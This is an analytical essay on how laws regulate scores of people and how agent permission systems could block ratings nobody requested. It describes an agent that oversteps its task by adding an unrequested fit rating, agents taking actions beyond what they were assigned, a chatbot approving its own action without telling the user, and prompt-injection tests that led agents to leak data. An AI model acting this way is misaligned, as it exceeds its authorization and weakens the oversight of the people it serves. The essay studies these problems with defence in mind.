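The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems intended for certain high-risk uses, most of them listed in its Annex III. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its intended purpose. It must also document how the system works, state how accurate it is and design it so that people can oversee it.

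This comes close to requiring evidence before anyone may score people. But for hiring, education and credit, the provider judges its own evidence, and national authorities can inspect it later. The provider also chooses the metrics. It might test a hiring tool by how often the tool agrees with recruiters' past choices, which would support the scoring step of Kane's argument but show nothing about job performance.

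Technical standards could make the requirements more specific, but they are late. The EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Partly because of this delay, the EU amended the Act in 2026, postponing the rules for Annex III uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

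Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. Agents may not stay exempt for long, because companies often replace the underlying models.

### When the EU would treat a rating as high-risk

In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), the European Commission explained how it would decide which systems are high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, but no final version appears to have come out by early December.

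One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the fit column. A tool compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, a list of the "top 5 candidates" or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters can override it but rely mainly on its ratings to make a shortlist. The Commission treats this tool as high-risk. In its view, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Workday and Meta both point out that people made the final decisions, but under the draft guidelines that argument would not take a hiring tool out of the high-risk category.

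A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) of the Act if its system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make. The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade the child is applying for performs a procedural task, because it doesn't evaluate the child. Software that scores or ranks its inputs, or marks documents as "useful" or "less useful", does more than a procedural task. A task isn't preparatory if the system recommends an outcome or evaluates the specific case.

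A system that does profiling, as the GDPR defines it, can't use any of the exemptions. A fit rating is profiling almost by definition, so a provider would struggle to exempt a tool that produces one.

The Commission distinguishes between describing applicants and evaluating them, which is close to the distinction between a summary and a score. Software that scores suitability or prioritizes some applicants is high-risk, while software that converts file formats, sorts degrees into standard categories or displays an applicant's employment history unaltered may not be. Qualitative judgments also count, so an agent would still be high-risk if it replaced a rating of 87 with the words "strong candidate". It is less clear how the Commission would treat an ordinary summary, because every summary involves choosing what to leave out and none of the Commission's examples of software outside the category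 does.

The Commission also wants to stop providers from avoiding the rules by dividing the work. For example, one agent might extract skills from each application, another might compare them with the job advertisement, and a third might put the summaries in order. The first agent might qualify for an exemption if it worked alone, but the Commission would assess all three as a single system if their combined output materially influenced who got an interview. It specifically includes agents that coordinate with each other.

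### Agents with no stated purpose

Classification depends on the intended purpose that the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. This works well for a product called a résumé screener. A general-purpose agent can also screen résumés, but its provider may never have mentioned that use.

The European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of an agent's intended purpose if the provider presents the agent as suitable for a broad range of work and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertisements show the agent ranking candidates.

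Read literally, this could make many general-purpose agents high-risk. Their providers would then need evidence about hiring, exam marking and lending, for customers they know nothing about. Most would probably find it easier to clearly exclude these uses. An employer that used the agent for hiring anyway might take on the provider's duties, because the Act transfers them to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The employer would then have to produce the evidence. It knows which job it is filling, but it may have no access to the model and no experience of testing one.

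The running example is harder. Suppose the provider had clearly excluded hiring, the employer asked only for summaries, and the agent added a fit rating that neither intended. A regulator could argue that the employer changed the system's purpose when the recruiter sorted the column, or earlier, when somebody first gave the agent a folder of job applications. Both arguments seem reasonable, but under the first, the duty to test the system before use would arise when the recruiter was already using it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when these duties move from one company to another.

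### Guidance for US banks

US bank regulators have expected banks to test their models since before most regulators were thinking about AI. Under guidance from 2011, a bank was supposed to have people other than a model's builders examine the theory behind it, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. A method with qualitative inputs could count as a model if its output was quantitative. An agent that read loan applications and rated them from 0 to 100 could therefore have counted as a model.

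On April 17, 2026, three federal regulators replaced this guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the new version. The new guidance still covers checking a model's theory and results, including for models bought from vendors. But it sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

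The new guidance doesn't apply to generative or agentic AI, because the regulators consider these "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion makes some sense. A validator can examine why a conventional credit model gives weight to missed payments, but can't inspect a language model in the same way, so the old methods may not transfer well. Still, banks now have detailed advice on validating a conventional model but none on validating an agent that rates the same borrowers. The regulators said they would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including agents, so they may eventually fill this gap.

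US lending already has a binding but narrow rule about evidence. Regulation B, which implements the federal law against credit discrimination, lets a scoring system use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only if its developer derived the system from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants and validated it by accepted statistical methods. The system must also be revalidated periodically. Even then, it may not count old age against an applicant. An agent that makes up a scale for each batch of applications could not meet these conditions.

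Regulation B doesn't require this evidence for every credit score. A lender without it can still evaluate applicants but may not use age in this way. Similarly, a scoring permission could let an unvalidated agent point out missing documents, for example, but not rank applicants.

### The federal hiring guidelines

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* have been the US government's main statement on when employers should validate hiring tests. Four federal agencies adopted them in 1978, including the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination. The Guidelines cover almost anything an employer uses to make employment decisions, including casual interviews and unscored application forms, so they would cover the fit column whether a person or an AI agent produced it.

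The duty to validate depends on how a procedure affects different groups. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants are men and half are women, and the agent flags 116 men and 89 women for interview. The selection rates are 23.2% and 17.8%, so the women's rate is 77% of the men's. Agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, so they would expect the employer to change the procedure, stop using it or show that it is valid.

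An employer can show this by comparing scores with job performance, or by establishing that the test samples the work itself or measures a quality the job requires. The Guidelines rule out relying on a test's reputation or its publisher's promotional claims. Under the same Guidelines, evidence good enough for a pass mark may not justify ranking people by score, as the recruiter did.

But nobody checks the evidence before the rating is used. Employers are supposed to keep records, and the evidence usually matters only if there is an investigation or a lawsuit. If the agent had flagged men and women at similar rates, and racial and ethnic groups at similar rates, the employer would not have needed to validate the rating, even if the rating had nothing to do with the job.

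The federal government is now withdrawing this framework. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. According to OPM, the federal government's personnel office, the Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that liability for disparate impact encourages employers to consider race. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), the office also presumed that selection procedures are related to the job, and only a procedure with "no plausible job-relatedness" could create liability for disparate impact.

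This would make a large difference to the fit rating. The statute requires the employer to prove that a rating with a disparate impact is job-related and necessary for the business, but under the opinion the employer might only have to point out that the agent read job applications. A rating based on applications would sound plausibly job-related even if nobody had checked whether it was.

In a rebuttal published on July 1, a group of former EEOC leaders argued that since 1964 the law has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that decades of Supreme Court decisions contradict the opinion. They also objected that the opinion would give employers wide latitude to use AI screening tools without validating them. The law firm Husch Blackwell says the opinion does not change the statute or bind federal courts, and that rejected applicants can still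 sue. The former officials are therefore right that an employer takes a risk by relying on the opinion, though the risk is smaller if the federal agencies no longer bring such cases.

OPM has already removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. But it kept the requirement that hiring procedures be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound job analysis. A federal office that ranked applicants by a fit rating an agent improvised would have trouble meeting any of these conditions.

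The EEOC has not finished withdrawing its own interpretive guidelines. It planned to rescind them in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent its plan to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have come out by early December. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported in June that the White House had renewed the separate duty to keep records until June 2029, although the EEOC also plans to propose dropping it.

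If the rescission goes through, employers will still have to defend practices that exclude one group more than another, but they will have no official method for doing so. Ogletree points out that courts might keep using the Guidelines' principles. Employers that carried out careful studies could lose the most, because they can no longer be sure the studies will protect them, while employers that never had any evidence lose nothing.

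### New York City's bias audits

Of these rules, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city has enforced since July 2023, most closely resembles an authorization requirement. An employer may not use such a tool to screen applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers software that produces "a score, classification, or recommendation", so it applies whether an agent or a conventional product does the scoring.

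The recruiter relied entirely on the fit rating to choose whom to interview, so the law would probably apply if the job were in New York City. The employer would then have broken it, because the agent had invented the scale that morning and nobody could have audited it.

The audit tests for bias but not for validity. For a numerical rating, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median, then divides each share by the highest one. If 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median, the ratio for women is 85%. But the recruiter interviews only about the top fifth, where the ratio in the earlier example was 77%. The audit can therefore make a rating look fairer than it is at the cut-off the employer uses. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can use even a tool with a very poor result once it has published that result.

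Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and an outsider would struggle to disprove this. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many did not use a covered tool.

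In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. City officials also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. This suggests that waiting for complaints doesn't work well when applicants can't see that a tool rated them. An audit requirement may still work, since the auditors found most of the problems by checking the companies directly.

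### Medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, and some software counts as a device. A 2016 law exempts certain software that helps health professionals make decisions. Among other conditions for the exemption, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, and professionals must be able to review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely primarily on them.

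Risk scores have been one of the main points of dispute. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software giving the probability of a specific disease generally did not qualify for the exemption. It relaxed the guidance in January 2026. Some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation or a longer-term risk estimate can now avoid the FDA's requirements if the doctor can check the reasoning. Software that warns of an emergency still counts as a device. In 2024, for example, the FDA authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, which rates a patient's risk of sepsis, after reviewing evidence of how well it worked. Epic's first sepsis model had reached hundreds of hospitals without such a review.

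Among these regimes, the FDA's has the strongest check on evidence because someone outside the company reviews it before the product goes on sale. But the exemption from this review relies on the doctor to catch mistakes, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment often accepted wrong suggestions even though they could examine every image themselves.

The FDA also looks at what a manufacturer intends its software to do. A company that sells a general-purpose agent for office work has not necessarily made a medical device, even if a nurse asks it to summarize 40 patient records and it also ranks the patients by risk. The hospital might have its own rules about such rankings, but the FDA would probably never see this one.

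### Marking exams in England

Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, said in 2024 that an exam board that used AI as the only marker of students' work would not comply with its regulations. Its concerns included bias, inaccuracy and the difficulty of explaining a mark. Exam boards can still use AI in other ways, such as checking whether human markers are consistent.

Ofqual's general rules are also unusually close to the psychologists' idea of validation. They require exam boards to ensure that a qualification is valid and reliable, minimizes bias and gives results that are comparable over time. The board is responsible for the evidence, and Ofqual can ask to see it. These duties apply whether a board uses an agent, a simpler program or a person.

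The restriction on sole marking differs from a requirement for evidence because it would stop even an AI marker that agreed with senior examiners more closely than ordinary markers do from working alone. That seems sensible while results vary as much as they did between the three British universities. But the restriction doesn't guarantee a second opinion. A marker who sees the AI's mark first may accept it, so an exam board would need people to mark at least some of the work before seeing the AI's result.

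### Scores that none of these rules reach

The table compares the regimes. The last column shows whether a score could fall under the rules if an agent made it.

| Rules | What triggers them | Evidence required | Who checks it | Agents covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The provider intends the system for a listed use | Tests against metrics chosen in advance | The provider, then national authorities | Yes, if the intended purpose includes a listed use |
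| US bank guidance | A bank uses a complex quantitative model | Checks of the model's theory and results, but not enforceable | The bank | No |
| Uniform Guidelines, partly withdrawn | Selection rates differ between groups | A study showing that the procedure is valid | Investigators and courts, after a challenge | Yes |
| New York City law | An employer relies mainly on a score in hiring or promotion | A comparison of results between groups | An independent auditor | Yes |
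| FDA rules | Software counts as a medical device | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, depending on the risk | The FDA, for many devices | Only if intended for medical use |
| Ofqual's rules | An exam board awards a regulated qualification | Evidence of validity and reliability, and a human role in marking | The exam board, overseen by Ofqual | Yes |

The rules don't cover some scores because Annex III doesn't list their use. It includes life and health insurance but not car or home insurance. It doesn't mention private landlords either, so an agent could rank prospective tenants by how tidy or quiet they seem without having to follow the rules. A rating of their ability to pay, however, might count as a credit score. The Commission also excludes credit ratings of companies, even when the company is small and its owner's income depends on the loan.

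In the United States, none of these rules requires a bank to validate an agent before it rates borrowers, unless the agent uses age as a predictive factor. An employer outside New York City can usually rank applicants with an untested agent and wait to see whether anyone challenges the results. New York City's law doesn't cover dismissals, so a manager there could, without an audit, use an old fit rating to choose whom to lay off. Ofqual's rules concern regulated qualifications, so they don't apply to a teacher who asks an agent to grade homework. The FDA is unlikely to see a ranking that a general-purpose agent makes for one hospital ward.

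Even where the rules cover agents, they are hardest to apply to scores that nobody requested. A provider can test a system for hiring if it knows customers will use it that way, and an employer can commission an audit of a tool it has decided to use. The employer in the example thought it was getting summaries, so it had no reason to arrange a test or an audit.

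## How an agent system could enforce a scoring permission

A check in the agent's software could catch a score nobody requested, because it would run even when the employer didn't expect a score. Agents already need permission to open files and send messages, but those permissions don't cover the conclusions an agent draws while working.

### What an agent's permissions cover today

An agent typically gets access to someone's files in three steps. First, it proves its identity so that other software can tell which agent is calling. A person then delegates some authority to it, often by clicking "allow". Finally, a server issues a token, a digital pass that lists the scopes the agent may use. The usual standard for this is OAuth, which lets people give an app access without sharing their passwords. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, requires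 the servers that issue tokens to use OAuth 2.1.

A scope is usually a short label. In Microsoft's *permissions reference*, Files.Read lets an app read the signed-in user's files and doesn't need an administrator's consent. Microsoft builds these labels from a resource, an operation and sometimes a constraint that determines how much data the app can reach. For example, User.Read covers the signed-in user's profile, and User.Read.All covers every user's profile in the directory.

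These labels can't specify what an agent may conclude from the data it reads. An agent with Files.Read could count the 1,000 applications, summarize them or rank the applicants, and the server would log the same authorized reads each time. The label doesn't limit who may rely on the result either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that such a scope leaves out the purpose of the task, the permitted recipients and when the task is finished.

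Adding more scopes doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can cause trouble by combining them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that permits reading documents and sending email but doesn't prohibit emailing confidential documents to an outsider. The hiring agent similarly combined permission to read applications with permission to write reports.

An inference may be unlawful even when the agent has permission to read the data behind it. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, the lender's agent is allowed to read a customer's name and guesses from it that she is a woman. They argue that the agent is then processing her data for a purpose she was never told about, which they consider unlawful under India's data protection act. The country's regulator has not yet ruled on the argument.

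### More detailed permissions

Several designs published in 2026 let a permission include more than a resource and an operation. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a system in which each grant has seven parts:

grant = (holder, purpose, data labels, operations, recipients, remaining hand-offs, revoked or not)

A program outside the language model checks every proposed action against the grant and blocks the action unless every part matches. If one agent hands work to another, the new grant can remove permissions but not add them, and it must allow fewer further hand-offs. Canceling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it.

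The researchers tested this on five office tasks, such as summarizing a confidential contract. The attacked runs contained hidden instructions to do something unauthorized, such as sending the contract to an outside web address. A small open model leaked data in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the system and in 9 with it. With the system, the model still completed all 45 runs that had no attack. The check took one or two millionths of a second.

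*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a signed token with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. An agent cannot increase either limit when it hands work on. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat delegation as a contract whose conditions the software checks at each request. For example, a user could let an agent edit proposals but not budgets, or give it authority that lasts ten seconds. Ibrahim and Li built this on existing open-source authorization software and measured the delay it added to large simulated permission systems.

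Narrowing permissions at each hand-off would help enforce limits on scoring. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents tend to carry out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, so a subtle misunderstanding can pass through a long chain of agents. If the hiring agent had permission only to summarize, it could not authorize a second agent to rate the applicants.

Purpose is harder to enforce than expiry. Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets*, point out that software can observe an operation but not the reason for it. Their example is a token that lets an assistant pay one merchant up to $50 this week. The assistant can pass on a narrower token, such as one for $20, but nobody can widen it again. However, the original token would allow a $50 payment to that merchant whether it settled an invoice or was a bribe. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*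 (2026) describes a system that turns a user's request into a short-lived certificate restricting which tools the agent may use, but the certificate also can't prove that later uses of the data fit the original purpose.

None of these designs appears to have a field for the kind of output an agent produces. Tran-Truong and colleagues' system could include a purpose called "summarize applications", but its monitor would check only that the agent's request had the right purpose, not whether the summary contained a rating.

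The closest parallels to a scoring permission are in software that evaluates AI systems. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a process for scoring chatbots that checks each score against a fixed format, records where it came from and controls its publication. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) ties an agent's readiness for release to a particular version and a declared use, such as judging creditworthiness. A scoring permission would apply similar controls to scores of people.

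### An illustrative design

The following design combines these parts into a scoring permission. It is an illustration, and nobody appears to have built it.

An agent system could enforce a scoring permission mainly by requiring the agent to call a separate scoring tool to rate an applicant, instead of making up the rating itself. The tool runs an approved instrument. Ordinary permission software can then allow or block scoring as it would any other operation, such as reading a file. *ToolFence* (2026) similarly uses a list of reviewed tools that text from outside parties can't change.

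The company keeps a register of approved instruments. An entry for the warehouse job might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quality measured | Chance of performing well in the first year as an order packer |
| People covered | Applicants for packing jobs at the company's two warehouses |
| Approved use | Choosing whom to interview |
| Procedure | Named model version, instructions and rubric, using application forms and résumés only |
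| Cut-off | 20%, set by the hiring manager |
| Base rate | Between 6% and 40% of applicants suitable |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when any part of the procedure changes |

The base-rate limits exist because, at the accuracy assumed earlier, interviewing the shortlist has the highest net benefit only if about 5% to 41% of applicants are suitable.

The personnel department controls the register. The agent's developer can restrict the agent further but can't add entries. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) divides authority this way, with the owner of the data setting the upper limit.

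Suppose the recruiter asks for summaries, as before, and the agent decides that a "fit" rating would help. It requests permission to produce one. The register has no instrument for "fit", so the software refuses, and the agent delivers the summaries without a rating.

If the recruiter asks the agent to rate applicants for the packing job, the agent can request the approved instrument. The permission server checks the job, the date and the model version, then issues a token that covers this folder of applications for one hour. The agent can make this request halfway through a task and could still read and write files afterward. The Agentic AI Foundation says that under the current Model Context Protocol, agents should keep the scopes they previously requested when they ask for more.

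The scoring tool returns a 24% chance for one applicant, with a record that lists the applicant, the number, the instrument, the approved use and the date. The tool signs the record digitally so that other software can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it. The company's hiring system accepts the score because the signature is valid and the approved use matches how the system will use the score. It would reject a "24" without a signed record, or the same record attached to a different applicant.

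Eleven months later, a manager asks another agent which recent hires need closer supervision. The agent finds the 24% score. Unlike the old "fit" field, the score's record limits its use to choosing interviewees, so the personnel system doesn't let the agent use it.

A new model version would suspend the entry until someone repeated the tests. *Authorization Architectures* also lists a changed prompt or model as a reason to withdraw an agent's credentials. If the provider doesn't announce its updates, the company could rescore its 200 old applications every week and suspend the entry when the results shifted. If a suspension came after the tool had rated 600 of the 1,000 applicants, the recruiter couldn't fairly compare them with the other 400, so the company would have to finish the batch on the old version or start again.

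Suspension also can't make people forget what they have already learned. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that withdrawing access doesn't take back information already delivered. The hiring system could stop displaying suspended scores, but the recruiter might remember them.

Mittal and Thakkar distinguish between making an operation practically impossible, having trusted software refuse it, and tracing it to someone afterwards. In this design, forging a valid record without the signing key would be practically impossible. The hiring system could refuse a score with no record, and a log could show who requested each rating. But the cryptography protects only the record that makes a score official. The agent could still write "72" in a report, and a recruiter could act on that number without a record.

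### Ratings in ordinary text

The agent can bypass the scoring tool, perhaps unintentionally, by putting its judgment in the summaries. It might call one applicant "outstanding" and another "adequate", put the best summaries first, or write a paragraph on each of 50 people and a line on each of the others. A busy recruiter could use any of these as a shortlist.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the kind of monitor they built can't fully prevent leaks of secrets. The same reasoning applies to ratings. A monitor that checks who is acting, for what purpose, on what data and for which recipient, but doesn't read the message, can't distinguish a summary with a rating from one without. If it allows one, it must allow the other. All nine leaks in the test of their system occurred in a task where the approved output was a public comment.

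The system could instead read the agent's output. Tran-Truong and colleagues also tested a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret. It stopped every leak in 26 attacks, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending the secret to someone entitled to see it. A monitor for scores would have a similar problem with a sentence like "scored 87 on the forklift test", which might be a fact from the application rather than a score the agent produced.

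*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a language model on a related task. The model read descriptions of 120 software tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous, and labeled what each could do, such as spending money or deleting files. If a user had banned one of these abilities, the system would have failed to block 14% of the tools that had it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

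Nobody seems to have published such figures for detecting ratings of people, but Yan's can be used as an example. Suppose a company's agents write 10,000 reports a month, and 200 contain an unauthorized rating. A detector with Yan's error rates would catch 172 of those and miss 28. It would also block 392 harmless reports, about seven in ten of all the reports it blocked. Employees might soon stop taking its warnings seriously.

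Some of these errors would be disagreements about what counts as a rating. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a test of whether agents exceed their authority, a human and an AI judge agreed on 97 of 100 cases. One disagreement concerned an agent that had permission to send a booking agent some performance dates. It also sent the venues, cities, ticket tier and a short memo. The human thought this went too far, while the AI judge treated it as useful context. Judges could easily disagree in the same way about whether "has a strong background in logistics" is a rating.

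A fixed format would avoid much of the guesswork. The reports folder could accept only a form listing each applicant's jobs, dates and certificates, sorted by application number. That would block the fit column, the adjectives and the ranking, but the recruiter would also lose the explanation of why someone's twenty years in logistics might matter. The agent would still choose which jobs to list, unless the form required all of them. The form may be worth the loss for screening 1,000 applications, but a fixed format would be a poor way to summarize a patient's history for a doctor.

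### Approving requests out of habit

The software could ask the recruiter to approve an unregistered rating instead of refusing it. This would be much easier to build than a register. But the recruiter would probably click yes to a message such as "Allow the agent to rate these applicants?", because a rating saves hours of reading and the message gives no reason to doubt the rating.

Yan's main experiment supports this concern. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Some participants approved or rejected each action. Others first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions.

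When those rules led to a prompt about an action beyond the task, people approved it 67% of the time (133 of 199). People who reviewed every action approved 40% of such actions. The comparison isn't exact, because people with rules saw only the actions their rules sent back to them. But people with rules also blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions overall, so the rules didn't make up for the lenient approvals. People in both groups reported feeling in control.

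Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. Developers can reduce prompts by confining an agent to an area where it needs no approval. Anthropic says this cut prompts in its coding agent by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This works for files because the software can enforce the boundary, but an agent confined to a folder of applications can still rate every applicant in it.

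Approval settings don't always work as users expect, either. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June. When one tool was set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes approved its own action, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. The paper also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, of which only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. A scoring permission that depends on suspending outdated instruments would need this feature.

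The software looks up the answer in the register, which avoids most prompts. People would still have to approve the entries, but far less often and with time to read the evidence. A careless entry could do more damage than a careless click because it would apply to every request. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside recipient to their grants, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor was working correctly. Similarly, an entry that approved a rating for "personnel decisions" would let a manager use the rating for dismissals.

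### Where to put the check

A company could check for permission where the agent makes the score, where other software receives it, or both. *Authorization Architectures* describes a general trade-off in which a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than a check close to the protected resource.

Scores partly reverse this trade-off, because the receiving system may have more information about how a score is used. A scoring tool has no way to detect whether someone will later consult a rating for a dismissal, and SCHUFA had the same difficulty with the banks that bought its scores. The software that processes dismissals can check whether a rating is being used for one. The table shows how the two checks would handle several situations in the hiring example.

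| Situation | Check where the agent makes the score | Check where software receives the score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the scoring tool for an unapproved job | Blocks the call | Not needed |
| The agent adds a fit column to its report | Catches it only by reading or restricting the text | No effect if the recruiter simply reads the report |
| The recruiter types a fit rating into the hiring system | No effect | Rejects it in the score field, but not in a notes field |
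| The recruiter gets a rating from a personal chatbot | No effect | Same as above |
| A manager tries to use an interview rating for a dismissal | No effect | Rejects it if the dismissal software requires a matching use |

The receiving check covers more of these situations, including scores from agents the company doesn't know about. *Authorization Architectures* calls these "shadow agents" and warns that burdensome rules encourage people to use them. A recruiter who can't get a rating from the company's agent might paste the applications into a personal chatbot. The hiring system would reject the resulting score because it has no valid record, as it would reject an outside vendor's score that lacked one.

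The receiving check is also simpler to build, since it only verifies a signature and compares a few fields. But every system that uses scores would need it. A spreadsheet wouldn't have it, and the recruiter could bypass it by reading a number from one screen and typing it into another. Checks between companies would be harder still. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, found none ready for general use that would let every service along a chain of agents verify which person started it. A company would therefore do best to start with its own hiring and personnel systems.

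A company with a limited budget would do better to start with the receiving check, because it can stop an old or unapproved score from spreading into later decisions. That check would not have stopped the recruiter in the original example, who sorted a column in a report and never entered the ratings anywhere else. To prevent that, the company would have to restrict what the agent may write, or rely on a detector that sometimes blocks harmless summaries and misses real ratings.

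## Arguments for and against a separate authorization

These checks are worth building only if unapproved ratings do more harm than an approval process would. Nobody seems to have published a full argument for or against a scoring permission for agents. Mukundan and colleagues come closest to arguing for one. The closest arguments against one come from a business lawyer and a software company, who oppose applying credit-reporting law to AI scores.

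### Why a permission might be justified

Mukundan and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why lawful access to records isn't enough to justify a conclusion about someone. Let o stand for what an employer has recorded about its workers and z for a hidden quality such as diligence. Any model of the two has the form

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Here p(o) is how common each kind of record is, and q(z | o) is the model's assumption about how diligent people with that record are. Changing q doesn't change the records, so the records can't show which q is right. Suppose 30% of warehouse workers leave within a year. One manager thinks the leavers lacked diligence, and another thinks they got the worst shifts. If the company never recorded who worked which shift, both explanations fit its data, and ten more years of the same data wouldn't show which is right.

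An employer might answer that it only wants to know who will stay. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a forecast can be useful without an explanation, if it applies to the current applicants and the employer can justify selecting on it. Their argument is therefore stronger against ratings of a personal quality, including "fit", than against forecasts of events.

Daniel Cohen, a lawyer who represents consumers, makes a more practical argument in Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026). Background checks sometimes mix up two people's records or include outdated ones, and Cohen argues that the cleaner the output looks, the harder these errors are for an employer to notice. A recruiter who reads that an applicant has a criminal conviction can check it, but a rating of 41 gives the recruiter nothing to check. The agent could list its reasons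 next to each rating, but a recruiter who sorted the column to avoid reading 1,000 entries is unlikely to read them.

Another argument is that each person loses too little to complain. In the example, 100 applicants are suitable for one job, so each has about a 1% chance of getting it. If the job is worth $10,000 more to an applicant than the alternatives, a rating that wrongly keeps that person off the shortlist costs them about $100 on average. Few people would sue over $100, even if they learned about the rating. But if 1,000 employers use the same model in the same way, and the ratings wrongly keep 30 suitable people off each shortlist, the losses add up to about $3 million.

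Opponents of separate authorization can point out that somebody else gets each job, so most of what a rejected applicant loses goes to another applicant. This argument is weaker if the model underrates the same people at every employer. A career-changer could then be rejected everywhere for the same reason and never learn what it was. Erin Kistler, one of the applicants suing Eightfold, told the New York Times that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues", as quoted by the National Law Review.

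Supporters can also say that evidence is easiest to gather before anyone uses a score. Roy and colleagues started with a résumé that had every required qualification and nothing else, on the assumption that any reasonable screener would at least shortlist it. They tested 15 résumés per job and ran each 20 times, so checking one model for one job took 300 evaluations, which an employer could do in an afternoon. Fixing a bad rating later means reconsidering 1,000 applications after the job is filled. Mukundan and colleagues propose that the institution sometimes also correct any records based on the rating and notify whoever received it.

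But a test that takes an afternoon covers only the scoring step of Kane's argument, not whether the ratings predict job performance. If authorization required all the evidence in advance, an employer could not collect some of it unless the rules let the agent rate people for a study in which no one acts on the results.

### Objections about use, wording and cost

Vendors usually argue that responsibility belongs to whoever uses the score, which is also an argument against requiring separate authorization. In the July brief quoted by MLex, Eightfold called the Fair Credit Reporting Act a lasting solution, "just to a different problem". Polenberg (2026), a lawyer who represents businesses, develops the vendors' argument in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, saying that courts should ask who gathered and analyzed the information, who delivered a report to someone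 else, and who controlled the system. Polenberg holds that responsibility belongs to whoever controls the system, because an AI model produces a rating only when somebody activates it, and its developer didn't choose the applicant or decide what to do with the result.

This is a reasonable defense for the maker of a tool that an employer bought to score people. It applies less well to the fit column, because the recruiter activated the agent to get summaries and nobody chose to have a rating. Polenberg also objects to courts stretching an old law, and says legislatures can write new rules for AI. One of those rules could require AI agents to have permission to score people.

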